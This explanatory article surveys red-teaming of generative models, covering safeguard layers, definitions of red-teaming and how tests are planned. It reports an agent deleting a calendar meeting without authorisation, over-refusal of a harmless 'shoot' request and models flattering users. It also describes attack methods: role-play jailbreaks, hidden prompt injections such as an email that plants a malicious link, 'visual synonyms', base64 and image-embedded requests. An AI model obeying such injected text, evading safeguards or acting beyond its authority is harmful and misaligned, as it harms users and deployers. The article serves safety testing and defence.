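# Red-teaming generative models: how researchers find flaws, and the skills the work takes

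## Generative models, their safeguards and the ways they fail

Red-teaming a generative model means deliberately trying to make it fail, on behalf of people who want to find and fix the failures. A generative model is a program that has learned patterns from a very large number of examples and produces new material of the same kind, such as text, images, speech, video or computer code. OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, runs on such models. The companies that build these models red-team them before and after release, as do academic researchers, government institutes and paid outside testers.

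The flaws that red-teamers look for depend on how a model turns an input into an output and on the safeguards its developers have put around it.

### How a model produces an output

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The software picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating this until the answer is complete. This process is called autoregressive generation. *Against The Achilles' Heel* (Lin, Mu and colleagues, 2024), a survey of 129 papers on red-teaming, distinguishes it from the abilities that training builds on it, such as following instructions.

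The picking step is called sampling. It is a weighted random choice, as *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) explains, and a setting called temperature controls how random it is. If the model gives token *i* a score $z_i$ and the temperature is $T$, the token's probability is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Suppose a model has only two tokens to choose from, with scores of 2 and 1. It picks the higher-scoring token 73% of the time at a temperature of 1, 88% of the time at 0.5, and almost always as the temperature approaches zero. At any temperature above zero, the same prompt can therefore lead to different answers, and a model that refuses a request once may comply on the fifth try.

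Even at a temperature of zero, models often give different answers to the same prompt. Horace He, in Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), gave an open model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City", and the texts diverged further from there.

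He traced the cause to traffic on the server. Server software processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch changes the order in which the chips add numbers. Computers round as they add, so a different order can give a slightly different total, which can change the model's choice when two tokens have almost equal scores. When He rewrote the operations so that batch size no longer mattered, all 1,000 answers were identical, though the model ran more slowly. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports similar effects from changing the number or version of the chips. The effects were largest in reasoning models, which write a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer, so an early rounding difference has more room to grow. Providers can also replace the model behind an unchanged name without telling anyone,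 as *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) points out. For any of these reasons, a tester may be unable to reproduce a failure she saw a day earlier, even if she made no mistake.

Most image generators work differently. Many use diffusion, which starts from random noise and removes it in steps, with the prompt steering each step. A different starting noise gives a different picture. Most speech systems either chain together a speech recogniser, a language model and a synthetic voice, or turn sound into tokens and process it directly. Pictures and sound give an attacker more places to put something harmful, and a filter built for words cannot check a photograph.

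An agent is a language model plus software that lets it plan, use tools and act over many steps. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review guided by more than 100 experts, calls this additional software "scaffolding". The model only produces tokens, but the scaffolding treats some of them as commands and carries them out, for instance to open a web page or send an email. An agent's wrong command may therefore change a file directly, whereas a person would have to act on a chatbot's wrong answer for it to have that effect.

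### The layers around a model

The same review distinguishes a model, such as GPT-5, from a system, such as ChatGPT, which combines several models with a chat window, web access and content processing. Some safeguards are part of the model and others are part of the system around it, and they come in a fairly fixed order.

In pretraining, the first stage, developers run billions or trillions of examples through the model over weeks or months. An algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that set how strongly its parts act on one another. The result is a base model, which continues the text it is given. Given a question, it may produce an answer or more questions, since both are common in its training data. It has not been trained to refuse requests. Developers can already remove dangerous material from the training data at this stage. According to the *International AI Safety Report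 2026*, this seems to work better for whole domains of knowledge than for narrow behaviours.

Developers then train the model for safety, starting with examples of good answers. Next, in reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate the model's outputs and an algorithm adjusts its weights to make the outputs they prefer more likely. In adversarial training, developers collect attacks that work and train the model to handle them properly. Refusal is therefore a learned tendency, not a rule written in code. Training makes a harmful answer less probable, but an unusual input can make it probable again. Training can also make a model refuse harmless requests. Lin and colleagues give the example "Where can I *shoot* a good photo?", which a model may refuse because of the word "shoot". If raters like agreeable answers, the model can also learn to flatter its users.

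The system prompt is text that the developer, or a business using the model, places before the user's message. A bank, for example, might use it to tell the model that it works for the bank's help desk and should not give tax advice. A system prompt is easy to write and quick to change. But the model receives it as tokens, just like the user's message, and must also be trained to give it priority over that message.

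Filters are separate programs, often smaller models, that check the input before it reaches the main model and the output before it reaches the user. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* rates them very effective against accidents and misuse, but notes that they use extra computing power and that some attacks get past them.

The outermost layer is account monitoring. A provider can look for signs of misuse in a user's activity and close the account. This can catch a pattern that no single message reveals, although a patient user can split a harmful task into innocent-looking pieces and spread them over separate conversations. Monitoring can also lock out researchers testing the model for good reasons.

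Large developers use these layers together because each one can fail. *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI's account of preparing its GPT-6 Astra model for release, describes trained refusals, then system-level classifiers, then offline detection and the disruption of threats. Agents get further protections. A sandbox blocks an agent's access to things it could damage, and a person can approve risky steps. OpenAI also runs monitors that check the written reasoning of Astra agents, trigger a review and interrupt high-risk activity. The layering helps, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that attacks still succeed at a relatively high rate, though that rate is falling.

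The number of these layers an attacker faces depends on their access to the model. With black-box access, a person sees only inputs and outputs, through a chat window or a programming interface. White-box access adds the weights and the activity inside the model. *Building Safe GenAI Applications* (Purpura, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) calls these closed-box and open-box access. Some forms of access fall between the two. For example, some companies let customers train a model further without showing them the weights. *Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Verma, Krishna and colleagues, 2024) also mentions a setting in some interfaces that an attacker can exploit to work out token probabilities.

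Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, such as DeepSeek's R1, which gives them white-box access to it. The developer's filters and account monitoring do not apply to a copy on someone else's computer, and the developer cannot recall it. Whoever has the copy can also train the model to stop refusing requests.

### The kinds of flaw

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. For example, a developer might set up a model as a homework tutor that should give hints but never full solutions. A pupil then asks for a short play in which a teacher reads the solution aloud, and the tutor writes it, including the solution.

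In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that the model processes. Suppose a man asks his assistant to summarise a recipe from a web page that contains, in white text on a white background, an instruction for any AI system to recommend a certain brand of butter. The summary recommends it, and the man may never find out why. Lin and colleagues apply the term more broadly, to manipulative content in any input, while Purpura and colleagues would call the butter case *indirect* prompt injection. The narrower definition above is more useful because it distinguishes a user who carries out an attack from one who is the victim of someone else's.

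A model can leak private data from its training data or from whatever the system has connected to it. It might reproduce a phone number that once appeared on a web page. A shop's chatbot with access to the order database might tell one customer what another has bought.

Models can also give ordinary users false or biased output. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked a leading open model for the first author's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. They explain such errors by noting that producing a valid statement is harder than recognising one. They prove that a base model's error rate is at least about twice the rate at which the same model, used as a classifier, would confuse valid statements with invalid ones. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model cannot work out one that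 is missing from its training data. If a fifth of the birthdays in the data appear exactly once, one should expect a base model to get at least a fifth of them wrong. Later training could teach it to say when it doesn't know, but most benchmarks give no credit for "I don't know", so a model scores better by guessing. Bias is harder to spot in a single answer because it may show only across many, as when a model writes a hundred stories about engineers and every engineer is a man.

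The last kind of failure is an agent acting without authorisation. For example, a woman asks an agent to find a free hour in her calendar this week. There is none, so the agent deletes a meeting to make room.

Only some of these flaws need an attacker. A vulnerability is a flaw that someone can exploit, and jailbreaks and prompt injections work by exploiting one. The wrong birthday involved no attacker, and Verma and colleagues stress that this sort of harm can arise without malicious intent. It can also be serious. *Language Models: A Guide for the Perplexed* (2023) recounts how two American lawyers used ChatGPT to prepare a court filing against an airline, and how a federal judge fined them both. Leakage and unauthorised action can happen with or without an attacker. The calendar agent deleted a meeting by mistake, but a hidden line in an email could have led it to delete the same meeting.

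The distinction affects how researchers test. For a vulnerability, they look for the worst input that a determined person can find, however rare it is in normal traffic. If a flaw needs no attacker, they mainly need to know how often ordinary people run into it and how it harms them.

### Why nobody can list the flaws in advance

Testers have no complete list of inputs to try on a generative model, partly because there are too many possible inputs. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10<sup>94</sup> possible messages of exactly 20 tokens, or roughly one sentence. The observable universe contains an estimated 10<sup>80</sup> atoms. Real inputs run to thousands of tokens and may include images, documents and the earlier conversation. Testing each input once would still not be enough, because outputs are sampled and the same input can produce different ones.

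Most of those strings are gibberish, but even gibberish can work as an attack. Purpura and colleagues describe attacks, found by calculation on a model's weights, that mean nothing to a human reader, though filters commonly catch such strange text. A tester also cannot assume that a model will behave well on one kind of input because it does so on another. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, could be attacked in languages that have little text online and that its safety training had not covered. Developers have since closed many such gaps, but new ones keep turning up. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites one crowdsourced effort that gathered over 60,000 successful attacks on leading models. Lin and colleagues therefore treat attacking a model as a search problem, in which the space of possible inputs is too large to cover and the attacker looks for the ones that make the model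 fail.

A second difficulty would remain even with more computing power. Testers need to know what a model should have done before they can call its output a failure, and developers have only partly written that down. The right behavior can depend on the user, since an invented detail that helps a novelist can harm a patient, and the same encryption code can serve a security engineer or a criminal.

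Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) measured the size of this gap in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*. They took pairs of values from a list of 3,307 and had models write requests that set the two against each other. In one, a user wants a paragraph promising the board that a move to cloud computing will definitely halve IT costs, with no caveats, and the assistant must choose between doing as the user asks and insisting on the caveats. The researchers gave more than 300,000 such requests to twelve models from four companies and scored how strongly each answer favoured each value. The models diverged substantially on more than 70,000 of the requests.

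Differences between companies' models don't necessarily indicate a gap, since the companies may want different things. Better evidence comes from five OpenAI models that share one published document on how they should behave. On requests where the five disagreed little, all of them violated the document in 0.7% of cases, as judged by a majority vote of three other models. Where they disagreed most, the figure was 9.7%, and on review the researchers found principles in the document that contradict each other or allow more than one interpretation. The judges agreed only about 70% of the time, although each had the full document. The requests were designed to pose conflicts, so the percentages are a poor guide to everyday use, but red-teamers look for such cases.

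## What counts as red-teaming

Most people who look for these flaws call their work red-teaming, but they disagree about what the word covers. Some use it for any safety test of a model, and others only for tests in which skilled people imitate an attacker. So when a company says it has "red-teamed" a model, it may mean that outside specialists spent months testing it or that a script ran once overnight.

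### From war games to chatbots

The term comes from US military exercises of the 1960s, in which a red team played the Soviet Union and a blue team played the United States. Verma and colleagues cite three crisis games at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the military, as an early example. *Simulation of Decisionmaking in Crises* (Averch and Lavin, 1964) compared the players' decisions with those people make in real crises, and considered how violence escalated in each. The military never settled on one meaning. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Department of Defense, described several types of red team in *The Role and Status of DoD Red Teaming Activities* and called the department's record with them "mixed at best".

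Security professionals later adopted the term. In their version, a client hires a red team to break into its network or building the way a real intruder would, often without warning the staff who defend it. The team then tells the client how it got in.

Microsoft set up an AI red team in 2018, before chatbots were common. The team first looked for ordinary security holes and inputs that fool older machine-learning models (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025, *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*). OpenAI first used outside testers for a major release in 2022, with its image generator DALL-E 2. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes how testers of the DALL-E systems got past the block on sexual images with "visual synonyms", words for permitted things that look like forbidden ones. OpenAI strengthened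 the block before release.

The term "red-teaming" reached a wider public in August 2023, when the White House co-hosted a contest at the hacker conference DEF CON. Thousands of people signed up to test eight language models, for instance by trying to make one reveal a fake credit card number. In *What Does AI Red-Teaming Actually Mean?* (2023), the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University, pointed out that even some of the organisers acknowledged that their use of the term was ambiguous.

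President Joe Biden defined red-teaming in an executive order that October. The Trump administration has since revoked the order and issued a new one in June 2026. Senator Mark Warner welcomed the new order's provisions but criticised the administration for revoking an earlier order that did some of the same things, The Record reported. The new order relies on companies' voluntary cooperation, according to Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026).

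### Three definitions

Biden's definition of AI red-teaming is still used though his executive order is no longer in force, partly because companies and researchers had already quoted it. The Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) describes red-teaming as structured testing that looks for "flaws and vulnerabilities" in an AI system. It says this testing is "often" done in a controlled environment and in collaboration with developers, and "most often" by dedicated teams using adversarial methods. Because these conditions are not required, almost any organised test for flaws qualifies. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *AI Hacking in the White House's Executive Order* criticises the definition for this, calling the result an umbrella term for potentially many kinds of tests.

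The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, published its own definition in the same month. Its *What is Red Teaming?* (2023) describes a structured process of probing for "harmful capabilities, outputs, or infrastructural threats". Microsoft's team has no comparable one-line definition. Bullwinkel and colleagues treat imitating real-world attacks as the core of the work, but their scheme for describing a test also allows for users who mean no harm.

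| | Executive Order 14110 | Frontier Model Forum | Bullwinkel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activity | Structured testing | Structured, repeated probing | Imitating attackers and ordinary users |
| Target | An AI system | AI systems and products, including their data and infrastructure | Models and whole products |
| What testers look for | Flaws, including harmful outputs, limitations and risks of misuse | Harmful capabilities and outputs, threats to infrastructure | Security and safety failures |
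| Adversarial methods | Usual but optional | Often part of the work | Usual, though the imitated user may be harmless |
| Who fixes the failures | Not specified | Teams apply safeguards, then test again | Product teams, after the red team reports |

All three include a target and a deliberate attempt to find its flaws. They leave open how freely testers must search, whether a person must do the searching, whether the developer must agree to it, and who must be told the results.

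### Whose intent matters

Participants in a workshop that CSET held in December 2024 generally agreed that red-teaming involves adversarial methods (CSET, 2025). Some red-teamers and researchers disagree, because the term now also covers safety tests in which nobody plays an adversary.

Much of this dispute comes from confusing the intentions of the tester, who wants to find a failure, with those of the user she imitates, who may not. In one Microsoft test, the team asked an image generator for scenes such as a secretary talking to a boss, without giving anyone's gender. They sent each prompt 50 times and labelled the people in the pictures by hand, to see whether the model kept assigning the same jobs to the same sex. An office worker making slides could have typed the same prompts, but the testers chose them because they suspected a bias.

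So a user who stumbles on a failure is not red-teaming, however bad the failure. The two lawyers who used ChatGPT to prepare a court filing were not red-teaming, because they wanted help with their case, but a tester who asked the same questions to see whether the chatbot invents law would be. CSET's *AI Red-Teaming Design* cites false legal advice to people without legal training as an example from a real exercise. Bullwinkel and colleagues argue that accidental failures deserve more attention than they get. They think harmful content is probably worse when a model produces it for someone who never asked for it than when it produces the same content for a jailbreaker.

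Ordinary use can still help red-teamers, who may guess wrong about how ordinary users behave. CSET suggests releasing a model to a small group first, as software companies do in beta tests, to learn how people really use it.

### How large the target is

Red-teamers can test a model on its own, the product built around it, or something larger. Microsoft tested both the model and the product for Bing Chat, its first product built on GPT-4. First, more than 20 specialists in fields such as law, security and policy tested the model before Microsoft added its own safeguards, looking for as many kinds of risk as they could find. Then more than 50 people tested the chatbot in weekly rounds, with safeguards in place. This second group worked from a list of known risks but also found new ones, according to the Frontier Model Forum.

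*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) argues for a much broader scope that includes a company's governance and the assumptions behind a design. It treats red-teaming as a way of thinking that managers and lawyers can also practise. *Red Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025), which draws on 26 interviews and observation of three public events, also looks beyond the finished system and asks who gets to decide what counts as bad behaviour. These questions are worth settling before a test, since testers will not look for harms that nobody has listed. But if a meeting about company policy counts as red-teaming, the term no longer distinguishes attacking a system from criticising the plans for it.

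How red-teaming differs from penetration testing also depends on the target. A penetration tester looks for technical ways into a computer system, within limits agreed with its owner. In traditional security, a red team does this too but may add deception and surprise, because it is imitating a particular enemy. Red-teaming a generative model may involve no penetration testing at all, since a person can talk a chatbot into writing hate speech without breaking into anything. CSET reports that some experts see such prompting as closer to stress testing than to security red-teaming.

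One product can also involve both. When Microsoft's red team tested an AI system for processing video, it found an outdated component that let an attacker upload a malicious file and possibly reach internal resources. A penetration tester could have found the same flaw without knowing anything about language models, but it was in the product Microsoft had asked its red team to examine, and testing the model alone would have missed it.

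### Searching and running a list

Suppose a company sends 1,000 harmful requests to its model and counts the refusals. This could qualify as red-teaming under the executive order's definition, since it is structured and looks for flaws. Bullwinkel and colleagues would call it safety benchmarking, which other teams at Microsoft handle.

A benchmark is a fixed set of inputs with a fixed way of scoring the outputs. Because every model gets the same inputs, a developer can compare two models or check that an update has not made one worse. But a benchmark tests only for harms that its makers had already thought of. For example, Microsoft's team had no ready-made test for whether a persuasive model could run telephone scams. The testers jailbroke the model, connected it to speech-to-text and text-to-speech software, and built a working demonstration of an automated scammer.

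Verma and colleagues compare benchmarks to the routine tests that programmers rerun after each change to their code, and red-teaming to finding a new bug and writing a test for it. In the same way, red-teamers' discoveries can become items in a benchmark. Examples from the weekly Bing Chat sessions, for instance, became the starting material for larger measurement datasets.

This distinction is less clear for tools. People commonly call NVIDIA's Garak a red-teaming tool, but in CSET's analysis it works much like a benchmark, convenient and fast but built around a fixed threat model. *When 'AI red teaming' becomes security theater*, whose author has built such tools, calls running a set of adversarial prompts "adversarial evaluation" and likens it to using a vulnerability scanner. The piece recommends such evaluation to everybody as a first step, but argues that the harder part is thinking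 about one particular system and its users and imagining how things could go wrong.

That seems the right boundary. A red-teamer may start from a list of inputs, but must be free to leave it when an answer suggests something new to try. This freedom is compatible with the word "structured" in the official definitions, because a plan can fix the target, the harms of interest and the time available without fixing the inputs.

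### Attacks without a person

If searching for flaws is what makes something red-teaming, a program may be able to do it. Google DeepMind tried this on a chatbot version of its language model Gopher. One language model wrote questions, Gopher answered them, and an automated scorer flagged the offensive answers. DeepMind also trained the question-writing model on the questions that had drawn offensive answers. The Frontier Model Forum says the method produced around 500,000 questions, which drew offensive replies as well as or better than questions written by people.

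Some definitions exclude automated testing. Inie and colleagues, who interviewed people who attack language models, include the words "a manual process" in theirs. Ahmad and colleagues count manual, automated and mixed methods. Bullwinkel and colleagues take a middle position. They rely heavily on their own automation software, PyRIT, but warn against using it to remove people from the process, since people still have to rank the risks and recognise new kinds of harm.

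Their warning is sound advice on doing the job well, but it is no reason to exclude automated search from red-teaming. People at DeepMind picked the target, decided that offensive language was a failure and read the results, while the program did the search. A script that replays stored prompts is a benchmark, whether or not a person runs it, because it doesn't search.

### Permission and reporting

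Suppose a hobbyist spends a weekend on a commercial chatbot, finds a jailbreak and posts it on a forum. She searched freely and by hand, intending to make the model fail. At DEF CON, this would have made her a red-teamer. But here the developer didn't ask her to test the model, and it learns of the flaw at the same time as everyone who might exploit it.

Unlike a real intruder, a traditional red team works for the organisation it attacks. The executive order uses a looser definition, under which developers are only "often" involved, and there is a good argument for it. Data & Society's *Recommendations for Using Red Teaming for AI Accountability* (2023) warns that a test run only by a company's own engineers may miss unexpected failures, because they are too close to the system, and does little for public trust. But outsiders may lack legal protection. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy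 points out that US law gives some protection to good-faith security research, but that nobody knows whether this covers someone who provokes a chatbot into discrimination or bad advice.

Whether people report the flaws they find is a better test of red-teaming than whether they had permission to look. Micah Zenko, who wrote a book on red teams, told IEEE Spectrum that the point of the exercise is to identify vulnerabilities and then fix them. An uninvited researcher who tells the developer about a flaw and allows time to fix it is therefore red-teaming, while someone who posts the jailbreak for others to use is not. Hobbyists fall somewhere between the two and may be unsure of their own motives.

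In a bug bounty, a company publishes rules, invites anyone to look for flaws and pays for valid reports. This removes much of the uncertainty for outsiders, who have permission to look and a place to send what they find. Ahmad and colleagues accept that red-teaming can happen through bounties and public challenges, but the bounty itself is a way of recruiting and paying people. In a typical campaign, the organiser chooses the team and can make sure that somebody covers the dull parts of the system as well as those likely to earn a reward.

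Audits also end in a report, but an auditor checks a system or a company against a standard and gives an opinion on whether it meets that standard. A red team can supply evidence for that opinion but cannot give it, because testers who find no flaw may have missed one in the time they had. Data & Society accordingly warns against treating red-teaming as a seal of approval. Experts on AI policy also seem to regard audits and red-teaming as separate. Verma and colleagues describe a survey in which 98% of participants agreed that leading AI laboratories should take a list of safety measures, which included third-party audits and red-teaming as separate items.

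### Testing what a model can do

Red-teaming is hardest to separate from capability elicitation, in which testers try to find the most a model can do. In 2023 Anthropic spent more than 150 hours over six months with biosecurity experts to find out whether its model could help someone cause biological harm. The experts first defined the threats and the obstacles a malicious person would need to overcome, then probed the model to see whether it helped with them. Anthropic called this red-teaming, and it fits the Frontier Model Forum's definition, which includes "harmful capabilities".

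Yet a model that knows a lot of biology has not necessarily failed at anything. The tester is measuring an ability, and safeguards may keep users from ever reaching it. Ahmad and colleagues treat thorough capability elicitation as a separate form of risk assessment that may need deeper access to the model. But their examples of red-teaming include scientists assessing the ability of OpenAI's o1 models to develop protocols for biology experiments, so even one company's account of its practice does not fully separate red-teaming from capability testing.

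CSET finds the distinction "particularly unclear", partly because people use the terms interchangeably or say "red-teaming" when they mean measuring a model's performance. The vocabulary comes from computer security, where it is fairly clear what it means to break in. It fits AI poorly because what counts as breaking a model depends on the context. There are also no agreed best practices to correct the habit. CSET also objects that red-teaming can show that a model is able to fail in some way, but people often treat that result as a guarantee or a measurement. For example, listeners may hear "We will red-team this model for safety" as a promise that the model will be safe, when it is a plan to look for problems.

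Anthropic's study suggests a further reason, which is that the experts had to defeat one safeguard to measure an ability. Refusals would have hidden what the model could do, so Anthropic's staff taught the biologists to jailbreak it. The staff also gave them an interface without the monitoring that public users face. The same conversation could therefore produce results about both the safeguard and the ability.

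When an expert asks a model for help with a dangerous procedure and gets nothing useful, the safeguards may have worked, or the model may not know the answer. In the second case, a more capable successor with the same safeguards could be dangerous. CSET proposes that tests of safeguards repeat the exercise on a version of the model without them. If only the unguarded version gives the help, the safeguards blocked it. If neither does, the test has revealed little about the safeguards.

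### A working definition

Red-teaming is a deliberate, open-ended search for ways to make a particular model or system fail. Red-teamers search on behalf of people who want the failures known and fixed, and they report the results to someone who can act on them. A red-teamer can be a person or a program, can play a criminal or a confused customer, and need not work for the developer.

This definition excludes the user who stumbles on a failure and the company that only runs a fixed list of prompts. It includes DeepMind's automated attack on Gopher. The hobbyist is a borderline case, and whether she counts depends on what she does with the jailbreak once she has it. The test of dangerous science is also borderline. It is red-teaming insofar as the testers are trying to get past safeguards, but finding out what the model can do once they are past them is capability elicitation. Many studies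 do both, so a reader has to check whether each result is about the safeguards or the model's capabilities.

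## How a test is planned

Before testing begins, the organisers of a campaign choose the harms to look for, the version of the model, the testers and the format of their reports. These choices largely determine whether the developer learns about the model's safeguards or its abilities. If the model can act on other computers, the organisers must also keep the test from harming outsiders. In 2026, models under test at OpenAI and Anthropic broke into the systems of real organisations.

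### Starting from the harm

Organisers first need a threat model, which states who might cause harm, with what access and resources, by what route and to whom. Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend the order Microsoft's team follows, which is to ask what harm a product could do in the world, then work back to the routes someone could take to cause it. They argue that this makes an operation more likely to produce findings tied to real risks. Experienced testers know many attacks that they can try on any product, but a tester who starts from a favourite attack may show that a poetry app can be made to swear without learning whether this would harm anyone.

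To find the likely harms, Microsoft's team considers what the system can do and where people will use it. Knowing what the system can do lets the team rule out some tests. For example, an attacker can disguise a request in base64, a standard way to write data as letters, digits and a few symbols. A large model may understand the disguised request and comply, but a small one may be unable to read it, so testing the small one for this would probably waste time. A useful ability can also be a weakness. When the team tested Microsoft's Phi-3 models, the larger ones generally followed instructions better, which may also have made them easier to jailbreak.

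The second question is how much harm a mistake could do. The same model could help someone write short stories or summarise patients' records for a hospital, and an invented detail is far more dangerous in the medical summary. A weaker model in a hospital may therefore need more testing than a more capable one in a writing app.

For each area of testing, OpenAI's planners ask what the risk is, who it would harm and who or what would cause it. In law, for instance, they ask whether the model makes up citations. Ahmad and colleagues report that the priorities for GPT-4 included the natural sciences, cybersecurity and the model's ability to act autonomously and seek power. For the image generator DALL-E 3, misleading pictures and biased depictions of people were higher priorities. OpenAI's own staff usually choose the first areas, because they have seen the early results and know how the company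 trained the model. Outside experts then narrow or widen the list.

OpenAI also gives some testers open-ended instructions and lets them explore beyond the list. Red-teamers testing GPT-4o's speech mode found that the model sometimes imitated the user's voice when it answered, a flaw planners would have struggled to predict.

A problem that planners expect can also turn out to be small. Microsoft did the later training of its Phi-3.5 models, including safety training, only in English, so its red team also tested them in Chinese, Spanish and Dutch. The models' refusals and resistance to jailbreaks carried over surprisingly well to the other languages. The team doesn't know whether this holds for languages with less text online.

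The threat model should also describe an attacker with realistic resources. Some attacks require full access to a model's weights and a lot of computing power, and most commercial products don't offer that access. Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft cite a study by Apruzzese and others of 100 web pages that seemed to have fooled a detector of fraudulent sites. The fraudsters had used simple tricks such as cropping an image or stretching a logo. The Microsoft team therefore recommends trying simple techniques first, since real attackers are more likely to use them. This advice suits a product facing ordinary criminals better than it suits an open-weight model, whose attackers have the access that more demanding methods need.

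### Microsoft's scheme for describing an attack

By October 2024, Microsoft's red team had carried out more than 80 operations on over 100 products. From this experience it developed a scheme for describing any attack or accidental failure:

- **System:** the model or product under test.
- **Actor:** the person the testers imitate, who may be a criminal or an ordinary user.
- **Tactics and techniques:** the broad stages of an attack, such as gaining access, and the methods used at each stage. The team also records the procedure, meaning the steps needed to reproduce the attack.
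- **Weakness:** the flaw that makes the attack possible.
- **Impact:** the harm that follows.

Where possible, the team takes its names for tactics and techniques from two public catalogues run by MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation. ATT&CK covers ordinary computer attacks, and ATLAS covers attacks on AI.

Bullwinkel and colleagues illustrate the scheme with an assistant that summarises a user's emails. The system is the whole assistant, including its connection to the mailbox. The actor is a scammer who cannot log in to the assistant but can email its user. His tactic is to get past the assistant's defences, and his technique is prompt injection. He hides an instruction in the email that makes the assistant add a malicious link to its summary. The weakness is that language models often fail to distinguish their developer's instructions from the material they are processing.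 The impact depends on the link, which might steal the user's private data or install harmful software if she clicks on it.

Keeping the fields separate lets a planner create a new test by changing one of them. For example, the actor could be a colleague whose email innocently contains the words "please ignore my earlier message". If the assistant obeys and leaves the earlier message out of its summary, the weakness is the same, but there is no attacker and the impact is a missed appointment. Separate fields also make it easier to see what a repair fixes. If the product team removes all links from summaries, it prevents any impact that depends on a link but leaves the weakness in place.

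Microsoft's published cases show how much the fields can vary:

| | Model that reads images | Chatbot with a distressed user | Video-processing service |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | A model that takes pictures and text | A general chatbot | A product that runs AI on uploaded videos |
| Actor | Someone who wants illegal content | Someone grieving or considering self-harm | An intruder |
| Tactics and techniques | Putting the request in the picture | Long conversations in the role of that user | Scanning the service, then uploading a malicious file |
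| Weakness | Too little safety training | Unsuitable safety training | An outdated software component |
| Impact | Help with illegal activity | Damage to the user's mental health | Access to internal resources |

The model that reads images usually refused a harmful request when the testers typed it, but often complied when they put it inside a picture. In the test with the distressed user, it was hard to decide what counts as a failure, because a reply can be polite and still do harm. Microsoft's team has been working with specialists in psychology, sociology and medicine on guidelines for such tests. The guidelines describe the scenario, give examples of acceptable and risky replies, and rank the possible harms by severity.

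The scheme has no field for how often an attack works or how many people are likely to encounter the failure, so it describes a finding without ranking it. Bullwinkel and colleagues accept that such frameworks are often too restrictive and suggest that other teams use only the parts that help them.

### Testing the product as well as the model

Two products built on the same model can be vulnerable to very different attacks because they connect it to different data and tools. An attack that works on the bare model may fail against a product that filters its inputs. Testing the model alone will also miss flaws in the software around it, like the one in the video-processing service.

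In one Microsoft operation, testers got a product to reveal some of its internal functions. They then used a prompt injection to make it write a program that called those functions, and ran the program to extract users' private data. The attack required both a model vulnerable to prompt injection and a product that would run the code and had access to private data.

Some flaws lie outside the model. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe how Weiss and other researchers reconstructed encrypted replies from GPT-4 and Microsoft Copilot. An eavesdropper could not read the messages but could see the length of each token as it travelled over the network, which was enough to work out much of the text. Nobody could have found this flaw by prompting the model, and only a safer way of sending the data could fix it.

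Testing the model separately is still worthwhile because many products may share it, and a flaw in the model can affect all of them. Separate testing also shows how much protection comes from the model's own training. If a product refuses a request, its testers may not know whether the model refused or a filter blocked the request first, and the next product built on that model may not have the filter.

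### Choosing a version of the model

In 2024, Ahmad and colleagues described four kinds of access that OpenAI could give its outside testers:

| Version | What testers can learn | What they may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Early snapshot without safeguards | First signs of new abilities and risks | The model's full abilities, and the safety of the finished product |
| Unreleased model with some safeguards | Whether the model refuses, and what later training has enabled it to do | The effect of safeguards still to come |
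| Unreleased model with safeguards in the model and the system | Whether filters and other system safeguards work | The effect of account bans and of detecting misuse |
| Deployed product | How all the safeguards and connected tools work together | Problems that users have met already |

The earlier a test is run, the more the developer can change in response, but the less the tested model resembles the one the public will use. Suppose a tester gets an early version of the model to write a convincing fraudulent email. The developer learns something about the model's abilities in time to adjust its training, but the result may be out of date by release. If she gets the same email from the deployed product, she has found a gap in the real defences, but criminals have had the same chance to find it.

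A snapshot without safeguards may understate what a model can do, because a model that has not had its later training is harder to use and less helpful. A poor answer may only mean that the model has not yet learned to follow instructions. Such a snapshot may also need its own engineering support, since OpenAI does not always keep these versions available.

In 2026, Anthropic ran cybersecurity tests on Claude models that had their safety training but lacked the filters and monitoring of the public versions (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). This resembles OpenAI's second kind of access. Anthropic removed the filters and monitoring to measure the models' abilities. For some other tests, it uses "helpful-only" versions, which also lack the safety training.

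Some outside reviewers now get access to much more than a model. In *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*, Abdullahi (2026) reported that researchers from METR, an independent AI evaluator, could use Anthropic's internal systems much as its employees do. They need that access for safety reviews, which are broader than red-teaming.

Such access can come with limits on what the reviewers may publish. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the investigation took 11 weeks. The agreement let Anthropic redact any non-public information and let METR disclose that redactions had been made. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most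 informative, saying it could help rival developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, but readers cannot fully check them. A red team that wants to publish its findings should therefore agree on publication terms before it starts.

### Instructions and reports

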